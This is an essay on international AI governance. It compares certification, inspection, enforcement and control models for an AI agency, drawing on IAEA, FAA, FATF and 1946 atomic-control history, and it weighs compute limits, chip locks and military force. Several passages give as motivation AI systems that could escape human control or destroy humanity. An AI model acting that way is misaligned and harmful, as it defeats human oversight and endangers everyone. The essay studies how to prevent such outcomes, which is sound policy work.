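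The attack badly damaged Iran's programme and reduced what everyone knew about it. Iran told the Board that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible", while the four Western governments behind the resolution cite the agency's view that no technical obstacle remains. Other states may conclude that telling inspectors where their facilities are exposes them to attack. An AI agency would soon face this problem, because a register of data centres would also show an attacker where to strike.

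The IAEA still has a good record with the large majority of states, which have never given it serious cause for concern. Belfield says most assessments judge it remarkably successful at monitoring and at building agreement on safeguards. It is hard to know how much of this success is due to the inspectors, because most countries had other reasons not to build a bomb. AI planners worry more about the slow cases, because a frontier training run takes months and a response after four or thirteen years would come several generations of models too late.

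### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues want a faster, less political procedure. Their International AI Organization would judge national regulators, which would do most of the inspecting of companies. It would cover only civilian AI, because military arms control is slow and private companies were doing most frontier development. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government.

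The organization and national regulators would first agree on standards, and each state would then pass a licensing law. In the version Trager and colleagues sketch, a company would need a licence to develop or deploy a model above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The company would have to describe the training procedure, data and hardware to its regulator in advance. Companies that train with a lot of compute would need a separate licence, as would data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre would have to turn away unlicensed developers and account for the chips it buys.

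Next, the organization would audit the state to check that its law matches the standard and that its regulator can enforce it. A state that passed would receive a certificate. A small country without enough experts could ask the organization to monitor its companies directly, while its own authorities imposed any penalties.

Trade restrictions give the certificate its force. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states. The ban could cover a medicine designed with a model from an uncertified country, for example. Certified states could also stop selling AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified ones. A country that lost its certificate would lose customers straight away, and would fall behind as its existing chips aged.

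Governments are often slow to impose sanctions because each would rather let the others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues propose making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that kept selling chips to an uncertified country would then be breaking the rules itself and could lose its own certificate. Enforcement would happen by default, and governments would have to organise to stop it. This version is harder to launch because every member has to commit in law. The departure of a large market could also set off a chain of exits. Trager and colleagues expect the regime would then fall back to voluntary restrictions, if it survived at all.

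The import ban looks difficult to apply. A customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a pill which model helped design it, so the ban would depend on paperwork that exporters have an incentive to falsify. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Withholding chips is simpler and would probably be more effective.

Leaving companies to their own national regulators has the large advantage of protecting their secrets. An international inspector who learns how a leading laboratory trains its models might pass the method on, and Trager and colleagues mention a belief that some states used the IAEA to pick up nuclear know-how. But the organization would then learn about a company mostly from the company's own government. This works if the company is cheating and the government is honest, but if the government is behind the cheating, its regulator will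 help cover it up.

Even an honest and capable regulator can miss something important. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was among the most respected aviation regulators in the world when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashes killed 346 people before the FAA grounded the plane in March 2019.

### Ratings in aviation, blacklists in finance

The FAA also rates other countries on whether they oversee their airlines to ICAO standards. It can bar the airlines of a country that fails, but it usually lets existing services continue under closer scrutiny and blocks new ones.

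The FAA took away Mexico's top safety rating in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States, and American airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican flights under their own names. Mexico reformed its aviation law and regained the rating in September 2023. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014, and India recruited more inspectors and regained its rating about fourteen months later. In both cases the penalty fell on an industry that wanted American customers, and the government knew what it had to fix.

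These cases are better evidence than the overall safety figures. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose several thousandfold. But aircraft, engines and air traffic control also improved enormously, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from the rules.

FATF's lists cover defences against terrorist financing as well as money laundering. The grey list contains countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under closer monitoring. The black list contains the worst cases, and FATF can call for countermeasures against them. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. That gives a government facing an election in a few years a strong incentive to pass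 a banking law.

The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listings by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) had significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing, as banks moved money away from listed states. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But nobody has a reliable way to measure whether criminals launder less money. An AI agency might have the same problem, with many countries adopting model regulations but little evidence about what happened inside the laboratories.

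Mexico and India gave up their old rules because they cared more about what the rating controlled. North Korea and Iran have both spent years on the black list, and a government that cares more about a weapon than about access to foreign banks will stay on it.

### An agency that goes into the data centres

Belfield's International AI Agency would stay closer to the IAEA. It would monitor companies and their clusters of chips, and might eventually send its own inspectors, whereas the body proposed by Trager and colleagues would certify whole jurisdictions. Belfield regards this as a difference of degree, since either body could take on some of the other's work. But it matters a lot for rivals such as the United States and China, because an inspector in the data centre can contradict a dishonest government more easily than an auditor who examines only the regulator, who usually can't do so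 at all.

The agency would begin with light checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. It would then monitor chips remotely, and later visit the largest clusters, perhaps checking only randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Much of the model's value depends on the technical question of whether these methods would catch a determined cheat. Like the IAEA, the agency would also spread the benefits of the technology, so members would have more than their reputation to lose.

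Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a non-compliant state would be unable to buy advanced chips until it came back into compliance. The agreement would play the same role for the agency as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for the IAEA. Only a handful of producers would have to take part: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Nearly all of the chip trade would be unaffected, because the agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips. Belfield argues that a state could not easily evade the sanction by stockpiling, since new generations make old chips uncompetitive within a few years.

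Belfield admits that the agreement could encourage smuggling, homegrown chip industries and training methods that need less compute. It could also look as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among those disadvantaged. Most seriously, Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, partly because of American fears of espionage. Such an agency could hold allies to common rules, but it could not reassure China about American laboratories or the United States about Chinese ones, which was the main reason for having a neutral inspector.

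### When cheating does not pay

Every design must meet the earlier condition that the chance of detection, *p*, times the loss from the sanction, *S*, exceeds the gain from cheating, *G*. If the gain is 10 and the chance of detection is 0.5, the loss must be greater than 20.

This assumes that states always punish a cheat and never punish anyone else. Iran's history suggests otherwise on both counts. Let *q* be the chance that states act on a finding, and *f* the chance that a state suffers the same sanction even though it complied, as Iran did when the United States left the nuclear deal. The condition becomes (*pq* − *f*) × *S* > *G*, because a threat deters only to the extent that good behaviour avoids it. For a gain of 10:

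| Chance of detection (*p*) | Chance that states act on a finding (*q*) | Chance of sanctions despite compliance (*f*) | Sanction must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 67 |

The numbers are invented, but the direction of each effect is real. Half-hearted enforcement doubles the penalty needed, and a modest risk of unfair punishment then raises it by another two thirds. Better inspectors can improve only the figures in the first column.

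States can probably meet the condition for commercial cheating. A government that ignores a safety rule to help its companies saves them some testing costs and perhaps a few months' delay, but it risks losing foreign markets and its supply of chips, which are worth much more. The FAA and FATF deal with cases of this kind, and Trager and colleagues sensibly limit their proposal to them.

Military advantage is much harder to outweigh with sanctions. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's leader, declared in the 1960s that Pakistanis would eat grass if that was what it took to get a bomb, and North Korea has endured most of the sanctions other countries could think of. Trade sanctions are limited because a country can lose only the trade it has. If the harshest sanctions would do 30 units of harm and the government values the weapon at 40, it gains by cheating even when detection is certain.

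Sanctions also take time to do harm. Suppose they do the offender 1 unit of harm a month, cheating gains it 10 units, and the chance of detection is 0.5. The sanctions then have to last more than 20 months to deter cheating. If the forbidden AI system gives its owner so much power that other states drop the sanctions after a year, the total harm is 12 units. Since the chance of detection is 0.5, the expected harm is 6, so cheating was the better choice. This delay especially weakens a chip cutoff, because a state that already has enough chips can finish its training run before the cutoff affects it.

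An agency can also reduce what states gain by building AI alone if it gives compliant states a share of the benefits of AI. Sanctions that take this share away would then be a harsher penalty. This might satisfy a government that wants growth, but it would do less for one that expects an attack.

### When a great power protects the offender

In practice, states found in violation often go unpunished because they have a powerful ally. In June 2011 the IAEA's Board found Syria in non-compliance over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007, and reported it to the Security Council. Russia and China were opposed, and the Council took no action. In March 2024, according to the Associated Press, a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of a similar monitoring panel for Iran,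 whose members the UN had never managed to appoint.

Shielding also happens outside the Security Council and involves countries other than Russia and China. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. The United States has never been on either FATF list, although assessors in 2016 gave it the lowest possible mark for transparency about who owns companies. The problem is worse for AI because the two leading powers are both permanent members of the Security Council, so each could veto its own punishment rather than rely on an ally.

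One answer is to impose sanctions without referring cases to the Security Council. Trager and colleagues call such referral highly politicised and too slow for AI. Under their plan, a certified state's own law would require it to stop trading with an uncertified one. The FAA likewise downgrades countries without a vote.

Another answer is to require a vote to stop sanctions rather than to impose them, as the 2015 Iran deal did. Under its "snapback" clause, if a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Vetoing that resolution would bring the sanctions back, so no permanent member could use its veto to block them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked the clause in 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September despite Russian and Chinese objections. An AI treaty could copy this clause,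 which is about as close as states have come to a sanction that no great power can stop.

The clause did more to settle whether the sanctions legally apply than whether countries will enforce them. Russia holds that the snapback was unlawful. Anadolu Ajansı's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) quotes the Russian delegation as telling the Council that the Iranian nuclear file was closed. A country that takes this view has little reason to stop trading with Iran. Without the expert panel, governments that do enforce the sanctions may set up their own monitoring team, as they did for North Korea. So *q* is no longer zero when a great power objects, but enforcement of the sanction is incomplete.

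Sanctions on chips would be harder to evade, because Russia could not supply the most advanced ones to a sanctioned ally. But the United States and its partners produce those chips. They could credibly threaten to cut off China, but they would be very unlikely to cut off the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. China would recognize this imbalance before signing an agreement.

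Against a great power, the most credible penalty may be that its rival stops holding back. The agency's report of a violation would release the rival from the treaty without a vote. Suppose the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma are yearly. A state that cheats undetected for a year gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Once inspectors expose it and the rival joins the race, it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2 every year. If detection takes one year and the open race lasts two, the state ends up 2 worse off than if it had complied.

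An agency that verifies and triggers sanctions can work without a court or a Security Council, provided that inspectors detect cheating quickly and the race lasts long enough afterwards for the sanctions to outweigh what the cheater gained. If a one-year head start is enough to win the race, somebody has to stop the training run before it finishes.

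## An agency that can itself compel compliance

An enforcement agency would have the power to halt a forbidden project while it is running. The case for one is strongest if a single training run could do irreversible harm. States can keep sanctions on an ordinary violator until it complies, but sanctions would achieve little once an AI system had escaped human control.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed design for such powers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt development of superintelligence. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They worry about governments that wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence. Such a government might accept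 years of sanctions to get it.

Even good deterrence leaves some risk. Suppose sanctions prevent all but one forbidden run a year, and each run has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe over twenty years is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Someone who doubts that any single run could be that dangerous has much less reason to go beyond sanctions. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, so the agency would have to stop forbidden runs without knowing which ones are dangerous.

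It would also have to be quick. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at half their maximum speed, take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP. Larger clusters would need roughly these times:

| H100 chips | To reach 10²⁴ FLOP | To reach 10²⁶ FLOP | To reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 12 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| **10,000** | 1.2 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
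| **100,000** | 3 hours | 12 days | 117 days |

No inspector could stop 10,000 chips from passing 10²⁴ FLOP, but the agency would then have almost four months before they reached 10²⁶. This is a good reason to set the legal limit well below the level people fear.

### From a written order to a military strike

The mildest form of compulsion is a binding order to pause or stop. Treaties normally bind governments, so each member country would need a domestic law that gives the agency's orders force against companies. The country's courts could then fine a company that disobeyed, and its police could close the site. The European Commission already has a similar power under the EU's AI Act. It can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and can fine the company for refusing.

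Elsewhere, an international agency would have weaker domestic powers to build on. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of forty legal instruments, lists no halting power in Utah's 2024 AI law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to stop producing illegal content, but that is very different from stopping a training run. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no enforcement powers in any of the national safety or evaluation institutes it covered, including those of the United Kingdom, Japan and France. An international order would therefore have to go through other regulators or the courts.

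Under a licensing law, a company may not start a training run until somebody approves it, even if officials are only unsure, whereas without one it may train until somebody orders it to stop. National regulators would normally issue and withdraw licences under their own law, though a treaty could give the job to the agency. Licensing rules can differ in what happens when officials do not reply. In an earlier version of MIRI's draft, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company could start a mid-sized run if the agency had not replied within 30 days. In the November 2025 version, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, so either country can prevent a run by doing nothing.

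Next, the few countries that make advanced chips and chip-making machines could deny them to the offender under their own export-control laws. An export ban leaves the offender's existing chips running, but a cloud provider can cut off rented computing power at once. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) combines the two in a system of graduated penalties. A first breach would bring compulsory repairs and closer monitoring. Serious or repeated breaches would go to a multilateral enforcement body, and the offender could lose both chip imports and access to shared pools of computing power.

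Chips could also be designed to stop working unless someone keeps authorising them. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and accept only signed permissions, each good for a certain amount of computation. When a permission ran out, the chip would stop computing until it received another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that chips could deactivate themselves under a cap on FLOP. Governments of chip-producing countries would require manufacturers to build in this mechanism, and buyers would accept it as a condition of sale, much as they accept phones that the maker can disable after a theft.

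This is the only power on the list that could take effect inside an unwilling country without police or soldiers, but it is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop a good version that could withstand a competent state covertly trying to break it, and they know of no significant progress since then.

The last resort is seizure or force. A host government's police can seize chips under domestic law. If the host refuses, only other states have the means to sabotage or bomb a data centre. Their two main justifications under international law are self-defence and Security Council authorisation.

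Self-defence is a weak legal justification for using force to stop a training run, because Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. A treaty could include each member's advance consent to such attacks, although lawyers would dispute whether that consent still counted once the government withdrew it. The treaty could not remove the rights of a country that never joined.

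### What the Security Council can authorise

International law mostly holds states to obligations they have accepted. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, names Chapter VII of the UN Charter as the most prominent exception. The Security Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order states to impose economic sanctions and cut transport and communications under Article 41. If it considers those measures inadequate, it can authorise force under Article 42. Chesterman thinks an AI emergency could be serious enough to justify Council action.

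A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on its peaceful settlement. That rule does not cover votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member accused of building forbidden AI could veto action against itself. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that AI governance needs some mechanism to prevent powerful actors from shielding themselves. Amending the Charter is an unpromising way to create one, because all five permanent members would have to ratify the amendment.

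The Council also has no army. The Charter's drafters expected members to place troops at its disposal, but no member ever made the necessary agreement. Instead, the Council authorises willing states to act.

Iraq in the 1990s is probably the closest the UN has come to running an enforcement agency for weapons. After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and created a special commission to oversee their destruction. The commission destroyed many of them, but Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years, even though it had just lost a war and faced the threat of more attacks. When Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, the United States and the United Kingdom bombed it for four days without a new Council vote. Inspectors did not return until late 2002.

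The Security Council could try to avoid a veto in each new case by voting once, in advance, to give an AI agency a permanent mandate to issue binding orders. In 1993 it used Chapter VII to create a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that had this power. A permanent member that later changed its mind could not end the agency's mandate alone, because that would take another resolution, which any of the other four could veto. But all five would have to allow the mandate in the first place, and they would be unlikely to do so unless it exempted them.

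### MIRI's draft agreement

The MIRI draft tries to solve this problem by putting the United States and China in charge. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, hand over their code, give supervised access to their data, and use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The agency could approve exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

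Within 120 days, members would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and run existing AI models on them. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement. If the agency could not verify what certain chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off.

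The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would steadily weaken a fixed limit on compute. Members would ban or control work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

This is the hardest part of the draft to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. They propose interviews, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. But they admit a few people with ordinary computers could work on an entirely different kind of AI without attracting much attention.

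The powers in the draft are spread over three levels.

| Who holds the power | What it can do | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Coalition Technical Body** | Refuse or pause monitored training runs; have chips switched off; approve chip transfers; decide which research to ban; tighten limits for 30 days in an emergency | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| **Executive Council (at first, the United States and China)** | Approve surprise inspections; require a violator to give up AI hardware; disable chips remotely; call for sanctions; recommend force | Either member, since both must agree |
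| **Member states** | Police their own companies and researchers; gather intelligence; impose sanctions; sabotage, seize or attack AI facilities | The Executive Council, which reviews sabotage, seizures and attacks |

A member may use force if it has "credible evidence" of a forbidden project anywhere, including in a country that never joined. It should first try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, unless time is too short. It must also publish a statement of what it is attacking and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate.

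For most countries, this would be an enforcement agency run by two foreign governments. Between those two governments, it would be much closer to a rather weak version of the verification model, because each could block a surprise inspection of its own sites. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on the agency's data, which both would receive in full. The earlier draft came closer to creating a real third party, because its council had 15 members and no vetoes, so eight votes could have sent inspectors into the United States or China. Scher and colleagues defend the newer arrangement as reflecting who actually has power over AI.

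To discourage withdrawal, a state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states could still attack it if it later seemed to be working towards superintelligence.

### Limits that become national law

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) relies more on domestic law and much less on force. Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running an AI system. The United States would start by asking companies to pause larger runs, while reserving the right to resume them if other countries did not follow. It would then negotiate with China and the other countries that make advanced chips to create an agency.

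The agency would agree on compute limits with these countries, and the limits would then take legal force in each of them. A country could arrange this by passing a law that bans training above whatever limit the agency has set at the time. A Japanese company that exceeded the limit would be breaking Japanese law, and a Japanese court could order it to stop. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved without waiting for every parliament to vote again, although some constitutions might not let a legislature delegate that much power.

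Controls on the chips would back up the law. Any cluster able to perform 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which is about 1,000 H100s by Aguirre's rough count, would need regular permission from a remote "governor". By default this would be the company that sold the chips, but several governors could share the role. If a chip needs signatures from *N* out of *M* governors, it takes *M* − *N* + 1 refusals to stop it, so if it needs three out of five, three governors must refuse. If the United States and China were the only two governors and the chip needed both signatures, either could stop the computation alone. This differs from the Security Council, where a permanent member's veto can block a decision to act.

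Chesterman's agency would have less power than either of these. It would police a few red lines. States would agree not to develop weapons that select and kill people without meaningful human control, or AI that nobody could control or contain. They would also prevent anyone from deploying an AI system that investigators could not trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer.

Tracing is the most practical part. AI systems might have to announce what they are, or carry a digital signature that nobody may remove. If an unidentified system attacked foreign banks, the agency would collect what governments knew about it and help find whoever was responsible. That person's government would then prosecute. States would remain the main enforcers, and a serious international threat could go to the Security Council. This agency therefore fits the verification model better than the enforcement model,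 despite its red lines. In 2021, Chesterman saw no immediate danger of an uncontrollable AI and suggested periodic reviews of whether research needed tighter limits, a schedule that looks far too relaxed in late 2026.

### An owner who refuses inspectors

Suppose intelligence reports point to 10,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse in a mid-sized country that has joined the MIRI agreement. A government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Executive Council can also call a surprise inspection, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. If the Council waited the full five days before calling the inspection, the chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP before anyone entered. That is five times the legal limit, but only a twentieth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

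The owner then refuses to open the door. The agency should first find out whether the government supports the owner, because the company may be acting alone. If the government has been deceived too, its police can enter the same day. The government can also have the electricity cut off. Ten thousand H100s use roughly 10 megawatts, and it would be hard to hide enough generators and fuel to replace that. Cutting the power is probably the best next step, because it stops the run without destroying anything.

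If the government sides with the owner, the agency has fewer choices. It could try to disable the chips remotely, but smuggled chips may never have had a lock, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to update the software on older chips. The lock is least reliable on the hidden chips that the agency most needs to stop. The run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little under four months. Export controls and sanctions would not stop it directly, but they might persuade the government to give in before then.

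The designs differ most on how compliance would be compelled. Aguirre relies on national law, locked chips and export controls, so a government that defied all three could finish the training run. Chesterman would let the Security Council decide how to respond. Under the MIRI agreement, any member could sabotage or bomb the warehouse if it judged this necessary and proportionate. The agency would supply evidence and perhaps a recommendation, but a member country would carry out the attack.

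### False alarms, war and dependence on states

A flagged site, such as a warehouse, might be innocent. Suppose the agency screens 1,000 unusual sites, one of which hides a forbidden run. If its methods catch 95% of guilty sites and wrongly flag 2% of innocent ones, it will probably flag the guilty site and about 20 innocent ones. Each flagged site then has only about a 5% chance of being guilty. If guilty owners refuse inspection nine times as often as innocent ones, a refusal raises that chance to about 30%.

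How much evidence the agency needs depends on how it plans to respond. Suppose a forbidden run would cause 1,000 units of harm on average, a temporary pause would cause 1, and an airstrike would cause 100, including the risk of a wider war. If there is a 5% chance that a run is forbidden, stopping it avoids 50 units of expected harm, which justifies a pause but not an airstrike. At 30%, stopping it avoids 300 units, which would justify even an airstrike if nothing milder could work. But a government that puts the harm of a forbidden run at 200 units would expect to avoid only 60 at the same 30%, and would refuse to attack. Two governments could therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree about an airstrike, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

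Pausing a training run is fairly cheap. At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. If the chips last four years, leaving them idle for a week wastes about $1.5 million, plus whatever the interruption costs customers. The developer can usually resume training from a saved copy, and the agency could pay compensation for a mistaken pause. The danger of false alarms is therefore a good reason to use reversible measures first, and a serious objection to airstrikes, but only a weak objection to letting an agency pause a run.

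Threatening war is even more serious when the offender has nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. If the United States would not attack a rival that did not yet have the bomb, an agency could hardly expect anyone to bomb data centres in the United States or China today. Sabotage carries less risk, but it may only delay a programme. A cyberattack, reportedly by American and Israeli agencies, had wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges by 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

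Scher and colleagues answer that the threat of force should make its use rare, and that world leaders who understood the danger would be willing to act. They also mention an alternative to attack, in which the United States and China would install kill switches in each other's large chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. This would avoid much of the danger of bombing, but each country would have to give its rival the power to shut down computers that its economy, and perhaps its armed forces, depended on. A government might also abuse that power by using the switch in an unrelated crisis.

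Critics can fairly say that many of these agencies are coalitions of states, because national courts would enforce the orders, national customs officers would stop the chips, and national armies would carry out any attack. Supporters can answer that domestic courts also rely on police they do not command. An agency whose orders already had legal force would save the weeks that governments might otherwise spend arguing about what to do, which matters because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips takes about seventeen weeks. That is an advantage over the verification model when the host government is willing to obey. If it refuses, the agency can act alone only when it already controls something the offender needs, such as the chips or the keys to them.

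## An agency that holds the dangerous materials and alone may develop dangerous AI

The main attraction of the control model is that the agency already owns the chips, so it does not have to force anyone to switch them off. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs, and several AI proposals draw heavily on that plan.

### Why the planners of 1946 gave up on inspection

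In January 1946, a US government committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. Their report is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) say they first tried to make inspection work, but less than two months later agreed unanimously that inspection alone offered no prospect of security.

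Their main difficulty was that the peaceful and military uses of atomic energy overlap. A country that wants nuclear power does nearly all the same things as one that wants a bomb. It mines uranium, refines it and runs reactors, which produce plutonium. If a treaty bans only the bomb, any country may lawfully get within a step of building one, and inspectors have to judge what that country intends to do next. Barnard and colleagues thought that no treaty of this kind could survive rivalry between nations. A government that suspected its neighbour would have a reason to start its own secret programme, and the neighbour could reason the same way.

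The practical problems were also serious. A single uranium enrichment plant of the time would have needed an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have had to check people as well as instruments. Able scientists would not want a job that consisted of looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they were inspecting, and could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

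The IAEA's later record suggests that this was too pessimistic about most countries, which have let inspectors into nationally owned plants for decades without trying to build a bomb. Iran is much closer to the case that Barnard and colleagues feared. It was allowed to own enrichment plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and those plants brought it close to having material for a bomb.

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive), Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority take over the dangerous work. It would own the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, and only it could do research on explosives. Countries would keep the safer reactors and most other research, under moderate controls such as licensing.

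The plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and on rich deposits of it occurring in relatively few places. Thorium could also yield bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. Whoever controlled uranium would therefore control every later step in making a bomb.

The Authority would still need inspectors, but its ownership would also give them a much simpler question to answer. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation whatever its owner intends, so inspectors don't have to find out where the ore is going, as they would if countries could mine it too. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light", and it is probably the best argument for the control model.

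Under the consultants' plan, the Authority would also have spread its plants across countries, so that if it collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would end up with all of them (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

### How the talks failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier and the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June 1946 and told the other delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had already changed the plan so that violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. He had also left mining and refining to private companies. This weakened the plan's central idea, because a mine run by anyone other than the Authority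 would no longer be a violation in itself.

Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto. The United States could have withdrawn after the survey, having kept its bombs and learned a good deal about the Soviet Union.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a treaty that would have banned atomic weapons and required countries to destroy existing ones within three months of it taking effect. Each country would have punished violators under its own law, and the Security Council veto would have stayed. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

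The commission voted on the American plan in December 1946. Ten members supported it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Baruch and Gromyko argued a lot about the veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. They consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946, the American government had given up on agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, and Soviet motives were similar.

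This makes 1946 a poor test of whether the scheme itself could work. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies the history to superintelligent AI, suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The creation of the weaker IAEA fits that view. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They draw a more hopeful lesson from the early stages, when a frightening new technology and a recent war led officials in the only country with the bomb to seriously consider giving it up.

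### What could the agency actually hold?

An AI agency would need a material to control, as a nuclear agency could control uranium. Some dangerous AI materials would suit this purpose much better than others.

| Material | Can the agency own it? | Can it store it? | Can it count it? | Can it withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip-making machines** | Yes, by buying the machines or their makers | Yes, in the factories where they stand | Yes, since there are only a few hundred of the most advanced type | Yes, while so few firms can build them |
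| **Advanced chips** | Yes, but other owners already have millions | Yes, in its own data centres | New ones, yes; older ones may be hard to trace | New ones, yes |
| **Model weights** | Legally, yes | Yes, on guarded computers | No, because anyone with access can make more copies | Only until someone leaks or publishes them |
| **Algorithms** | Only inventions that remain secret or patented | Only as secrets | No | Only until someone else works them out |

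Chip-making machines are the closest match to uranium mines. They need regular servicing, and nobody can make the best chips without them. An agency that owned these machines could decide how many chips the world produced and who received them. It would also run one of the world's most important industries, and the same factories make the processors in phones and cars.

AI chips are harder for an agency to take over than uranium. Barnard and colleagues noted that uranium and thorium had only limited commercial uses in 1946, so an authority could take them over with little disruption. AI chips already have valuable uses throughout the economy. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that restricting access to chips becomes difficult or impossible if national economies depend on the same chips that can produce advanced AI. The agency could probably avoid this problem by controlling only large clusters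 of chips. A cluster above the permitted size would then be a violation in itself, like an unauthorised mine.

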